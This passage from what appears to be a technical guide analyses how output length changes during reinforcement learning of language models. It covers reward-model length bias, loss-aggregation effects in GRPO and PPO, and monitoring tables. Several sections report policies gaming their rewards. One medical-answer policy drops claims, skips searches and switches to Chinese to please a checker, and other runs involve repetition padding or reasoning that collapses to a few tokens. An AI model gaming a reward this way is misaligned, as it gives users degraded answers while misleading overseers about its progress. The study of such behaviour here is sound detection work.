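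In the RLCD run with mismatched answers, the added pairs reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.67 to 0.43 without hurting accuracy, but the trained policy's outputs grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO. A lower correlation in an audit of the starting model's outputs does not guarantee less lengthening, so a team that repairs its reward model still has to monitor output length during training.

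Outputs also grew longer when training used no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raised the mean length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

### The pattern in newer models

These experiments used small models that are now several years old, but output length still grows sharply when newer models are trained. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models on chat prompts for 400 steps. They turned off the models' reasoning mode and scored responses with a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model. They compared plain GRPO with their own method, group relative reward rescaling (GR3).

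The results were tested on two sets of chat prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval score is corrected for length, but the Arena-Hard score, which comes from a judge's comparisons, is not.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
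| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard and raised its score by 13.4 points. GR3 raised the score by 15.6 points with almost no added length, so the extra tokens were unnecessary. But plain GRPO still improved the model, even on the benchmark that corrects for length.

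Qwen3-4B's answers also doubled in length on Arena-Hard, where its score rose by 19.2 points, but its score fell by 6.2 points on AlpacaEval. The two runs used the same recipe and had nearly the same growth in length on Arena-Hard, but only one of them lost quality once the benchmark corrected for length. Someone watching token counts on those prompts could not have told which one. The AlpacaEval prompts give a slightly better clue, since the smaller model's answers grew 2.7-fold there and the larger model's 2.1-fold.

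GR3 multiplies each reward by a factor that falls as the output gets longer:

new reward = R / (1 + α × length / group's mean length)

Li and colleagues chose multiplication because a fixed deduction for length gives a bad short answer as much credit for brevity as a good one. Every subtractive penalty they tested, whatever its strength, quickly shortened the outputs and lowered the task reward. With multiplication, an answer that earns little reward can gain little by being short. Dividing by the group's mean length also allows longer answers to prompts that need them.

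To choose α, they ran a short calibration phase and took the largest value that almost never gave a negative advantage to an answer with its group's top reward and average length. For chat, this was 0.00133. Such a small value probably works because of how they computed R. They subtracted the score of a reference answer from the answer's score, then mapped the difference to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends.

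A group might contain two answers, one half the average length and the other one and a half times the average. Early in training, the short answer might match the reference answer's score and the long one beat it by 0.5. Their values of R are then 0.50 and 0.62, and the length factor makes no practical difference. Later, they might beat the reference by 6.5 and 7. The gap in raw score is the same, but R is now 0.9985 and 0.9991, so the length factor gives the short answer the higher reward. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so even tiny differences produce full-sized advantages when all the rewards are close together. This would explain why lengths first rose and later fell under GR3, but climbed throughout under plain GRPO.

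Using several reward models does not necessarily remove a bias toward length. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tracked output length while training a 7-billion-parameter policy in six ways. Outputs approached the maximum length under PPO with no KL penalty, and also under a method that averaged the scores of four reward models and subtracted a penalty when the models disagreed. The four models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they could share a bias toward length without disagreeing.

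Taking the lowest of the four scores led to shorter outputs, as did a KL penalty. Dai and colleagues' method penalizes tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. It kept outputs at a moderate length without a length term, and the quality score from a larger, independent reward model kept rising. These results come from one set of experiments, but they are a good reason to include padded and shortened pairs in an audit even when several reward models agree.

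### When people want longer answers

A reward model's preference for longer answers is often correct, because longer answers can have more of what people care about. When Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate news summaries from 1 to 7, the first three sentences of the article scored highest, averaging 6.23. They were also the longest summaries, at 475 characters. The human-written summaries averaged 314 characters and scored 5.54.

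How much ratings rose with length also depended on the source of the summaries, so no single bonus per token would fit all three sources. Each additional 100 characters came with a rise of 0.87 points for the larger RLHF policy, 0.38 for the supervised model of the same size, and only 0.14 for the human-written summaries. Diminishing returns could explain some of the gap between the RLHF policy and the human-written summaries, which were already much longer. But they don't explain why ratings rose less for the supervised model than for the RLHF policy, since the supervised model wrote the shortest summaries of all.

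Whether a longer answer is better also depends on the question. In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, the shorter answer won between 37% and 44% of the comparisons. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about which mixture a strong magnet can separate. The starting model gave a short, wrong answer. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron and aluminum nails, then added a paragraph of well over a hundred words about magnets, glass, cups and salt. The answer had become more accurate but far too long, and a single score can't show both changes separately.

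Averaging a reward model's length bias over many kinds of prompts can hide a serious problem. Suppose people value another 100 tokens at +0.4 on how-to questions and −0.4 on simple factual ones, while the reward model gives +0.4 on both. The reward model matches people's values on the how-to questions but overvalues the extra length by 0.8 on the factual ones. With equal numbers of each, the average bias is 0.4. The audit and the length monitor should both report each type of prompt separately, because harmful growth would appear mainly in the factual answers.

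The relationship between length and reward may also be nonlinear. The length-only reward from the control run is an extreme case. If outputs are spread evenly on both sides of the target L, the correlation between length and reward is zero, even though the reward depends only on length. A policy that starts below the target will produce longer outputs until it reaches L, and its length curve will then level off as though training had stabilized. Plotting the mean reward for each length band reveals this kind of bias even when the correlation is zero.

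An independent judge can show how much of the lengthening was worthwhile. In the earlier example, the reward model gave short, medium and long outputs 0, 1 and 2. Suppose people, using the same scale, would give them 0, 1 and 1, because they like some detail but gain nothing more from the longest answers. As the shares move from 60/30/10 to 10/30/60, people's average score rises from 0.4 to 0.9. The policy has improved, but by half as much as the reward increased. Real judges and reward models rarely share a scale, so the team can plot both sets of scores against length and look for the length beyond which only the reward keeps rising.

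### What to do with the result

An audit is positive if the reward model favors longer outputs more than people do on the same pairs, or if adding worthless padding raises an output's score. A positive audit is enough reason to repair or replace the reward model before paying for a full run. If the run goes ahead anyway, the team should expect outputs to lengthen and should not treat the reward curve as a measure of progress. The most useful extra check is to have an independent judge compare new and old outputs of similar length, because a policy that gained reward mainly by writing more will show little improvement in that comparison.

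An audit that finds a preference for length does not show that a particular run has gone wrong. Longer outputs alone do not justify stopping a run either, since Qwen3-8B scored better under plain GRPO even as its outputs lengthened. For each type of prompt, the reward model's preference for length should match the preference that people show on the same pairs. Forcing the correlation between length and reward to zero would train the policy to leave out detail that people want, because their own preferences produce some of that correlation.

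A reward model that does not give longer outputs higher scores can still have other flaws. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model to score harmlessness, and its scores fell slightly as outputs got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3. PPO did not lengthen the outputs, but they eventually started to look strange, which suggests that the policy was exploiting another flaw.

A reward model that passes tests for length bias early in training can still fail them on outputs produced later. Dai and colleagues tested one of their reward models on pairs that matched an output sampled during training with one from the starting policy. When the new output used only tokens that were plausible under the reward model's training data, the reward model picked the better answer about 76% of the time. When it contained implausible tokens, accuracy fell to about 58%, and such outputs became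 more common as training went on. The team should therefore rerun the padding tests and the comparison with people on outputs from saved policies, especially after a large change in length.

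## Telling useful reasoning growth from exploitation and from loss-function bias

When a program checks the answer, padding alone doesn't increase the reward. Outputs can still lengthen far more in these runs than in the chat runs above. Sometimes the policy is learning to solve harder problems by writing out more reasoning, but the growth can also come from how the training code averages the loss or from a length bonus added to the reward. An alarm triggered by any large increase doesn't distinguish between these causes, so reasoning runs are the main source of false alarms.

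### How much of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's length was useful

The best-known case of healthy growth in output length is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose AIME accuracy rose about fivefold under a reward for correct answers and proper format. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave this model and its base model 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They measured average output length in characters, excluding truncated outputs.

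| Outputs | Before training | After training | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0-fold |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9-fold |
| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9-fold |

Correct and incorrect outputs grew in length by nearly the same factor. Training turned most of the wrong answers into right ones, so the correct outputs probably grew partly because they came to include answers to harder problems.

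According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers also caused a jump in the length curve when they raised the output limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400. Performance jumped too, probably because the old limit had been cutting off reasoning that would have reached a correct answer.

Counting phrases such as "wait" and "verify" can't show that the extra tokens are useful, though people often read this kind of growth as a sign that the policy has learned to check its own work. Liu and colleagues found such phrases in the starting model's outputs too. They then took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its reasoning and sampled 100 outputs for each. On nearly half of these questions, the outputs in which it reconsidered were no more accurate than the others. Reconsidering may still have helped the policy explore during training.

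Later experiments on how much length a reasoning model needs used smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Li and colleagues trained one of these models for 800 steps with plain GRPO, with GR3 (their method, which reduces rewards as outputs lengthen), and with a rule that withheld reward from correct outputs over a fixed length.

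| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |
| No reward above 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| No reward above 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |

GR3 used 32% fewer tokens than plain GRPO on AIME and 58% fewer on the easier MATH500 problems, and scored higher on both. The fixed cutoffs did little harm on MATH500 but lowered AIME scores by 6 to 8 points. Much of the length was therefore unnecessary, especially on easier problems, but hard problems did need long outputs.

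Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, shortened the responses of two similar models by training them further on just eight MATH problems. Across four benchmarks, average response length fell by 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 40% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy rose slightly, because a large gain on science and engineering questions outweighed drops of 1 to 3 points on each of the three mathematics benchmarks.

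### How dividing by length favors long errors

The training code has to combine thousands of per-token terms into one loss. The original GRPO first averages the terms within each output and then averages over the outputs, a rule known as *sequence aggregation*. If we leave out clipping and any KL penalty, the resulting gradient for a group of G outputs is

(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ / |oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log π(oᵢₜ)

where Aᵢ is output i's advantage, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and π(oᵢₜ) is the probability the policy gave to its token t. Every token in an output gets the weight Aᵢ/|oᵢ|. With an advantage of −1, each token of a wrong 200-token answer has a weight of −0.005, while each token of a wrong 2,000-token answer has a weight of −0.0005.

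Suppose these two answers share their first 199 tokens, and then one stops and the other continues. The update penalizes stopping ten times as heavily as continuing, so the policy's next wrong answer is more likely to be long. For correct answers, the same division favors short outputs, because their tokens get larger positive weights. The bias toward length therefore matters most on hard prompts, where most outputs are wrong.

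The gradient of the expected reward contains no such division. It is the average of

(R − B) Σₜ ∇ log π(oₜ)

where R is an output's reward and B is a baseline, such as the group's mean reward. Every token gets the weight R − B, however long the output is. To restore this, Liu and colleagues replaced each output's own length with a constant, such as the maximum length. They called the corrected method Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right."

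Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always solves or almost always fails. In a group of 16 outputs, the standard deviation is 0.24 with one correct answer and 0.5 with eight, so the division roughly doubles the weight of the harder prompt relative to the easier one.

In the main comparison, the researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on MATH problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Length rose along with the reward in both runs. When the reward began to level off, outputs kept growing under GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their length. Accuracy on five benchmarks was similar, and Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave a similar result. Its accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, which could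 easily be mistaken for emerging long reasoning, but the correction removed much of the growth in length.

Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so these comparisons don't show how much of the difference came from the length division alone. They also don't show that the bias caused DeepSeek-R1-Zero's growth in output length, and Liu and colleagues claim only that it may have contributed. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each output as a unit and doesn't divide by its length, but the formula isn't enough to determine how the training code averaged tokens.

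You can't tell from an algorithm's name whether a run has this bias. PPO's formula doesn't divide by output length, but in March 2025 the researchers found that the PPO code in TRL, OpenRLHF, verl and two reasoning projects did. Anyone interpreting a length curve should check the line of code that averages the loss.

### Why another derivation gives a different answer

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, worked out when GRPO lengthens outputs and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. An output of |a| tokens that ends on its own contains |a| − 1 tokens at which the policy continued and one at which it stopped. Reinforcing a token at which it continued favors longer outputs, and reinforcing the stop token favors shorter ones. For a group of N outputs, the net pressure toward length is

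Φ = Σ Aᵢ(|aᵢ| − 1) − Σ Aᵢ = Σ Aᵢ|aᵢ|

The last step works because the advantages in a group add up to zero. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, this becomes

Φ = Nσ(L_cor − L_inc)

where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and L_cor and L_inc are the mean lengths of its correct and incorrect outputs. The pressure is positive only when correct outputs are longer than incorrect ones. Han and colleagues conclude that a policy can't gain reward under GRPO just by writing more.

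The CLIFF derivation gives every token in an output its full advantage, and the CLIFF training code uses *token aggregation*, which sums the terms for all tokens and divides by the total number of tokens. A token in a long incorrect output then gets the same weight as a token in a short one, as it does in Dr. GRPO. The two results are compatible because the bias toward long incorrect outputs comes from sequence aggregation, which the CLIFF derivation doesn't use.

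Repeating the CLIFF calculation with sequence aggregation, where each token's weight is Aᵢ/|aᵢ|, gives a different condition:

Φ = 2Nσ(h_inc − h_cor)

Here h_inc and h_cor are the averages of 1/length for incorrect and correct outputs. Short outputs dominate an average of 1/length, so a few short incorrect outputs can push lengths up even when incorrect outputs are longer on average than correct ones.

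Token aggregation also creates an imbalance, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Balanced Aggregation*. If wrong outputs are 1.8 times as long as correct ones, they get 1.8 times the weight in the update that they would get at equal lengths. Balanced Aggregation averages over tokens separately for outputs with positive and negative advantages, then weights the two averages by the number of outputs in each set. This removes the imbalance between the two sets without giving short errors extra weight per token.

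This example compares the rules on a group of four outputs. Two are correct, each 1,000 tokens long with an advantage of +1. The other two are wrong, 200 and 2,000 tokens long, each with an advantage of −1. Weights are in thousandths, after dividing by the number of outputs or tokens.

| | Token aggregation | Sequence aggregation | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per token, correct outputs | +0.238 | +0.250 | +0.250 |
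| Weight per token, wrong 200-token output | −0.238 | −1.250 | −0.227 |
| Weight per token, wrong 2,000-token output | −0.238 | −0.125 | −0.227 |
| Share of total weight on wrong outputs | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Pressure on length | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |

The same outputs can push length up or down depending on the line of code that averages the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, warns that averaging over all tokens favors length because long outputs contribute more to the loss. That holds when the long outputs are correct, but when they are wrong, their larger contribution pushes the policy away from writing them again.

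The CLIFF result has limits that matter for monitoring. It assumes that every output ends with a stop token, but truncated outputs have none, and because they nearly always score zero, they usually push length down. The calculation also assumes the model is equally likely to stop at every token, so the sign of Φ is more informative than its size. Finally, "correct" means whatever the checker accepts. If a flawed checker accepts answers that list many guesses, accepted outputs may be longer than rejected ones, and exploitation will then lengthen outputs as the formula predicts.

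Plain GRPO lengthened outputs in Han and colleagues' experiments. The formula can explain this if correct outputs tended to be longer than incorrect outputs to the same prompt. Testing that explanation requires comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect outputs within each prompt. Benchmark averages are not enough, such as the 3,518 tokens for correct outputs and 11,519 for incorrect ones that Fatemi and colleagues measured for a small distilled model on MATH500.

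Neither standard rule, token aggregation or sequence aggregation, is clearly better for accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps. Averaged over the four combinations, final accuracy across six benchmarks was 40.2% with Balanced Aggregation, 39.3% with sequence aggregation and 38.4% with token aggregation. Token aggregation did better on the model whose output lengths varied more, and sequence aggregation did better on the model with a larger length gap between correct and incorrect outputs. These accuracy differences are modest, but a team should still compare length curves only between runs that average the loss in the same way. By the time of this work, verl's default was token aggregation, so upgrading the library could change the length curve even if the reward stayed the same.

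### Growth with no success at all

Fatemi and colleagues give a mathematical argument that PPO also favors long errors. PPO usually estimates advantages by passing the final reward back through the output, multiplying it by a factor λ for each token. With the common setting λ = 0.95, the shares add up to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20. If the code then averages over an output of T tokens, the average advantage is about

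R / (T(1 − λ))

where R is now the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, this is −0.05 at 200 tokens and −0.005 at 2,000. The average penalty is again ten times smaller for the longer error. For a correct answer, the average gain is larger when the output is short.

The formula leaves out an error term that comes from changes in the value model's predictions between tokens. This term can be up to 20 times the largest such change, and it doesn't shrink as outputs get longer. At 2,000 tokens, changes of 0.00025 per token could cancel the whole effect in the worst case. The argument is therefore more reliable for short outputs than for the very long ones that cause most concern.

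To test for loss-function bias, the researchers trained a small distilled model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. The reward stayed at −0.5 throughout, but outputs grew and the loss fell. The close match between the length and loss curves is weaker evidence of this bias than it looks, because the loss has length in its denominator and would fall whatever made the outputs longer. Still, the growth wasn't reward exploitation, because the proxy reward never rose, and there was no sign of better reasoning, because the policy never solved a problem.

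For GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues object to the explanation behind Dr. GRPO because a longer output adds terms to the sum as well as increasing the divisor, so the output's total weight stays the same. But the weight on each token still falls, and the choice between stopping and continuing happens at individual tokens. They propose instead that a negative advantage makes the stop token less likely, which delays the end of wrong answers. A negative advantage also makes the output's other tokens less likely, though, so the net effect depends on the balance that the CLIFF calculation is meant to measure.

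GRPO behaved very differently on four unsolvable problems, where rewards did not differ within a group and only the KL penalty was left to change the policy. Outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter outputs incurred a smaller penalty. This was another large change in length unrelated to reward exploitation.

A KL penalty can also lengthen outputs. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in which outputs can grow longer as KL divergence falls. The policy may have been returning to the longer outputs of its starting model. If a team still computes KL divergence, plotting it beside length will help identify such cases.

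Problem difficulty therefore affects what a length curve means. When Fatemi and colleagues trained a model on AIME problems that it solved between 16% and 38% of the time, accuracy rose as outputs got shorter, under both PPO and GRPO. A monitor should report prompts the policy never solves separately from those it sometimes solves, because length growth only on the unsolved prompts is more likely to come from the loss function.

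### When the reward includes length

Some teams have rewarded length directly, hoping to encourage deeper reasoning. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested the reward

R = length / maximum length + C

where C is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer always beats a wrong one, since correct answers score between 1 and 2 and wrong ones between −1 and 0. Outputs grew faster than with any other method in the comparison, but accuracy fell and fewer outputs finished within the limit.

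Ranking right outputs above wrong ones doesn't help when every output in a group is wrong. Such a group would not change the policy without the length bonus, but the bonus makes length alone determine the advantages, even when the outputs differ only slightly in length. As a result, the hardest prompts train the policy only to write more.

The same study also tested a subtler method, training only on questions whose correct outputs were longer than their incorrect ones. Outputs got longer, as the CLIFF formula predicts under this condition, but accuracy fell again. Selecting those questions linked length to success in the training data without making longer reasoning more useful.

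Only one of the methods avoided a clear loss of accuracy. It gave a bonus for words such as "wait," "verify" and "alternatively," up to a cap of 20. The researchers added the cap to keep the policy from earning extra reward just by repeating these words.

More careful length rewards can also fail. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* used a reward that favored short correct answers over long ones but penalized long wrong answers less than short wrong ones. This kept lengths more stable than a plain reward for correctness and improved benchmark results. With enough training, though, the policy began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, which reduced the penalty without solving them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer approaches even as it wrote more. A penalty on repeated phrases shortened the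 outputs and improved accuracy. In another test, the reward for correct answers increased with length, and the outputs became dramatically longer.

CLIFF contains a less obvious reward for length. A teacher model finds the first mistake in a wrong solution, and a setting called λ (unrelated to PPO's λ) controls how much credit the policy gets for the correct part before that mistake. At λ = 1, a policy can earn more credit by writing correct but pointless steps before its mistake. Han and colleagues compared values of λ on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

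| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| CLIFF, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| CLIFF, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| CLIFF, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Going from plain GRPO to λ = 0 added 227 tokens and 4 points of accuracy. Raising λ to 1 added another 453 tokens and lost 1.7 points, so most of the extra length was unnecessary. But a team that compared only λ = 1 with plain GRPO would conclude that the extra length had helped, because accuracy was still higher.

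Rewarding length doesn't always cause repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded a policy for format and length without checking its answers. Repetition, measured by the longest repeated stretch of text in each output, was high at first, mostly because the policy wrote the answer box several times. It fell sharply within 15 steps and stayed low, much as it did in a run that rewarded correct answers. The policy also improved on mathematics problems. A length reward is a good reason to monitor repetition, but it doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward.

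Growth can become harmful even when the reward contains no length term. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, two models rewarded only for correct answers wrote longer and longer outputs until they reached a 16,000-token limit. Training accuracy then fell because many outputs exceeded the limit. This drop resembles damage from exploitation, but testing the saved policy with a higher limit can show whether the reasoning itself has become worse.

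### Healthy runs in which outputs get shorter

Whether a policy's outputs grow or shrink during training depends a lot on their starting length. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* reports two successful runs in which length moved in opposite directions. A 32-billion-parameter base model started with outputs of about 500 tokens, and they grew as its AIME accuracy rose from 2% to 37%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 29% to 39%, while its outputs became slightly shorter. The researchers think it was dropping redundant steps that it had copied.

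Outputs can also keep getting shorter after accuracy stops improving. Wu (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for 93 steps and found that scores leveled off before step 30. For the rest of training, the model wrote less and less unnecessary text after its final answer. Most of this excess came from a small share of extremely long outputs, which became rarer. Counting the tokens after the final answer would reveal a change like this and requires only a search for the answer box.

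A decrease in output length can be harmful even when the score on one benchmark holds steady. Li and colleagues tested another method that penalizes correct outputs for being long relative to their group. At its stronger setting, the AIME score was 41.3, about the same as under plain GRPO. On MATH500, though, outputs shrank from 5,788 to 1,265 tokens and the score fell from 87.2 to 60.5. The policy's reasoning had stayed long on hard problems but become too short on easier ones.

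In other runs, reasoning almost disappears. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a policy that got rewards only for correct labels and cut its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), outputs first became much longer while the reward dropped, then shrank to 9 tokens as the reward recovered. Both papers call this reward hacking. Whether the shortening is harmful depends on the task. A policy that labels posts just as accurately without an explanation uses less compute, but it has failed if moderators need to know why it removed a post.

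### Reading the measurements together

Accuracy at a fixed token budget helps separate useful growth from waste. It is the share of all outputs that are correct and no longer than a set length, and a team can compute it from its stored rows without generating new outputs. Suppose a policy answers 60% of held-out questions correctly, and 50% of all the questions correctly within 4,000 tokens. If the figures later become 72% and 50%, the extra length has come with more correct answers and no loss of accuracy within 4,000 tokens. If they become 60% and 38%, the policy is solving as many problems as before but using more tokens to do so.

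The token budget can change which of two models scores higher. Liu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on five mathematics benchmarks and measured an average accuracy of 28.5% with a 3,000-token budget and 54.7% with 8,000. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model of the same size, scored 43.0% and 45.9%. A team should therefore use at least two budgets, such as the starting policy's 90th-percentile output length and the longest output it would accept in deployment.

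Using the table below requires an independent check of held-out accuracy, a fixed set of prompts, and comparisons of correct and incorrect outputs within each prompt. Its rows combine results from different models and training recipes, so each interpretation is a starting point for investigation.

| Correct outputs | Incorrect outputs | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy at a fixed token budget | Repetition and truncation | Reading it supports |
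|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | Longer | Rises | Steady or rises | Steady | Useful reasoning growth |
| Longer | Longer | Rises | Falls | Steady | Useful growth with some waste; the policy takes longer on problems it could already solve |
| Steady or shorter | Longer | Steady | Steady | Truncation may rise among incorrect outputs | Loss-function bias; check how the code averages the loss |
| Longer | Longer | Steady or falls | Falls | Repetition rises, often with truncation | Padding; look for a length bonus or a flaw in the scorer |
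| Longer, close to the limit | Longer, close to the limit | Falls, but recovers with a higher limit | Steady | Truncation rises, repetition steady | The length limit is too low for the policy's reasoning |
| Shorter | Shorter | Steady or rises | Steady or rises | Steady or falls | Healthy removal of unnecessary text |
| Much shorter | Much shorter | Falls on at least one type of task | Falls on the same tasks | Steady or falls | Lost reasoning, from a length penalty or a shortcut to the reward |
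| Reasoning almost gone | Reasoning almost gone | Steady | Steady or rises | Steady or falls | Greater efficiency if only the answer matters; exploitation if people also need the explanation |

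## Exploits that shorten outputs or leave their length unchanged

An alarm triggered only by longer outputs relies on the scorer giving too much reward for extra words. But a policy can satisfy some scorers more easily with fewer words, and other scorers have flaws that barely involve length. Whether outputs get longer, get shorter or stay the same length depends on which flaw the policy learns to exploit first.

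### A claim checker that favored short answers

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters to answer medical questions. The policy can search a collection of medical texts before answering. A separate model, the checker, splits the answer into individual claims and compares each one with the retrieved passages. It labels the claim as supported, contradicted or neither, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

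R = b(1 + φ)

where b is a base score for matching the reference answer and having an acceptable format, and φ is the average verdict over the answer's claims. A supported claim contributes its confidence, a contradicted one contributes −1.5 times its confidence, and an undecided one contributes zero. Length earns very little directly, because the format part of b stops rising at 80 characters.

With a strong checker, the policy's answers shrank by two thirds. Ji and colleagues explain that fewer claims meant fewer contradictions. But φ is an average, so dropping claims at random would not raise it. The policy raises φ by keeping its safest claim and dropping the riskier ones.

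Suppose a short answer makes one claim, which the checker supports with confidence 0.9, so φ is 0.9. A fuller answer makes four claims. The checker supports two, contradicts one and leaves one undecided, again with confidence 0.9, so φ is (0.9 + 0.9 − 1.35 + 0)/4, or about 0.11. If neither answer matches the reference exactly, b is 1/6 for the format plus a quarter of the word-overlap score. Even if the fuller answer overlaps twice as much with the reference (0.2 against 0.1), its reward is only 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the short answer.

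One training question asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease. A policy trained with the strong checker replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker found one claim in this answer and marked it as supported, even though the answer would tell a worried patient very little.

The strong checker was GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that discouraged undecided verdicts. Without safeguards, the average answer fell from 394 characters to 130. The researchers then changed the setup several times:

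- They deducted 0.3 for answers under 50 characters and 0.5 for a missing answer tag. The average recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of outputs now made no search, so the policy was answering from memory.
- They added a bonus of 0.1 for searching. The share of outputs that searched rose to 96.6%, and the average answer slipped back to 141 characters.
- They limited the searches, checks and turns available for each question. The policy then wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese, although all the training data was in English. Ji and colleagues think that a checker set up for English was less likely to contradict them.
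- They told the policy always to respond in English and retrained it, which ended the switch to Chinese.

An alarm for growth above the original 394 characters would not have gone off during the shortening, the repair or the relapse. Comparing each version with the previous one would have been worse, because the recovery to 216 characters would have looked like success just as the policy stopped searching. Those answers were still 45% shorter than the originals.

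The first repair, a penalty for answers under 50 characters, raised the average length even though it was already 130 characters. If the penalty worked directly, many answers must have been far shorter than the average or missing altogether. The 10th percentile of length would show this, which is a reason to track more than the average.

Teams should plot the number of tool calls separately from output length, because skipping a search removes only the few words of the query from the policy's token count. They should also plot the language of the output, especially if they measure length in characters, because Chinese takes far fewer characters than English to express the same thing.

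### The order of events in the medical run

Ji and colleagues also plotted four measures over the run with the strong checker and no safeguards. The checker's reward leveled off near its maximum around step 50. Answer length collapsed around step 60, searches dropped around step 110, and non-English text appeared around step 140.

A length alarm in this run would have come about 10 steps after the checker's reward leveled off, too late to warn that the policy was learning to satisfy the checker. But it would have come about 50 steps before the policy gave up searching and 80 steps before it changed language. Pausing training at step 60 to read some answers could have prevented both changes.

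This timeline also complicates the researchers' account that each repair exposed the next exploit, because all the changes appeared in a single run without repairs. The repairs may have affected how far each exploit went, but they were not necessary for the later exploits to appear.

In a comparison run, the checker was a small classifier trained on clinical text. It classified 54% of the final policy's claims as supported, compared with 86% for GPT-4o-mini. The checker's reward stayed lower, and answer length, searches and language were stable throughout. An alarm for shortening would therefore have correctly flagged the other run and not this one.

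Two runs with one random seed per setup are very little evidence, and the step numbers are approximate. The strength of the checker also doesn't fully explain the exploitation. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained with the same classifier, did not end up with the same failures, although the classifier marked 85% of the claims as supported.

The study gives only weak evidence on how much answer quality suffered. Similarity to physicians' answers was 0.591 after training with GPT-4o-mini and 0.600 with the classifier, a gap Ji and colleagues consider small enough to be noise. The GPT-trained policy in this comparison still searched about once per question, so the scores don't measure the harm done when a policy stops searching. The changes in behavior are better evidence of exploitation than the scores.

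### A minimum length restored the words without the reasoning

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* trained a policy to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a given benchmark, and to explain its prediction. The policy's outputs shrank to 9 tokens. The reward added 3 points for the right choice and subtracted 3 for the wrong one. It also added or subtracted half a point depending on whether the output had tags around the reasoning, and another half point depending on whether it had the word "Answer:". An output with nothing between the tags could therefore earn the full 4 points.

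The collapse followed a sudden increase in length near step 24,000 and restored the reward to about its level before step 23,000. One plausible explanation is the 3,600-token limit. An output that reached the limit before choosing an idea would lose points, so once many outputs were doing this, answering at once had a much larger advantage in reward. The researchers did not test this explanation.

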